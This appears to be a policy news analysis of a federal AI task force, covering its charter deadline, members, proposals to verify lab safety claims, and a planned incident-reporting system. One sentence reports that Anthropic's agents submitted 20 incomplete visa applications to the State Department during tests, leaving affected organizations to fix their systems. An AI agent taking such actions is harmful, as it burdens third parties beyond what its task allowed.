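President Trump announced a federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that a 120-day deadline began when the task force adopted its charter on October 15, so its recommendations are due around February 12, 2027. If the White House counted from the announcement, they would be due about February 1.

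The task force may strengthen some outside checks. Clayton has said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a developer is responsible if its AI breaks into a website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In an early case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help the affected organizations fix their systems. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, wants the government to be able to verify the labs' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check their work.

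It isn't clear how much of this will become compulsory. The charter reportedly proposes examining whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Instead, it asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, including the control of models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the effort lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

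The membership may worry people who fear military control. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic over limits on Claude, is a vice chair. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that he will build the system through which labs report incidents. Pete Hegseth, who designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, is also a member. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon would have to tell one of its opponents about its worst failures. But Michael also has good reason to want early warnings, because the Pentagon uses these models. CNA reported that by November 12 he was describing progress on national reporting standards.

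A reporting system run by defence and intelligence officials could inform the government without informing the public. Officials could classify their analysis of an incident, though the lab would normally remain free to publish its own findings. Congress could protect that freedom by requiring the lab to tell the public too by a set deadline, with short extensions while it repairs a dangerous flaw.
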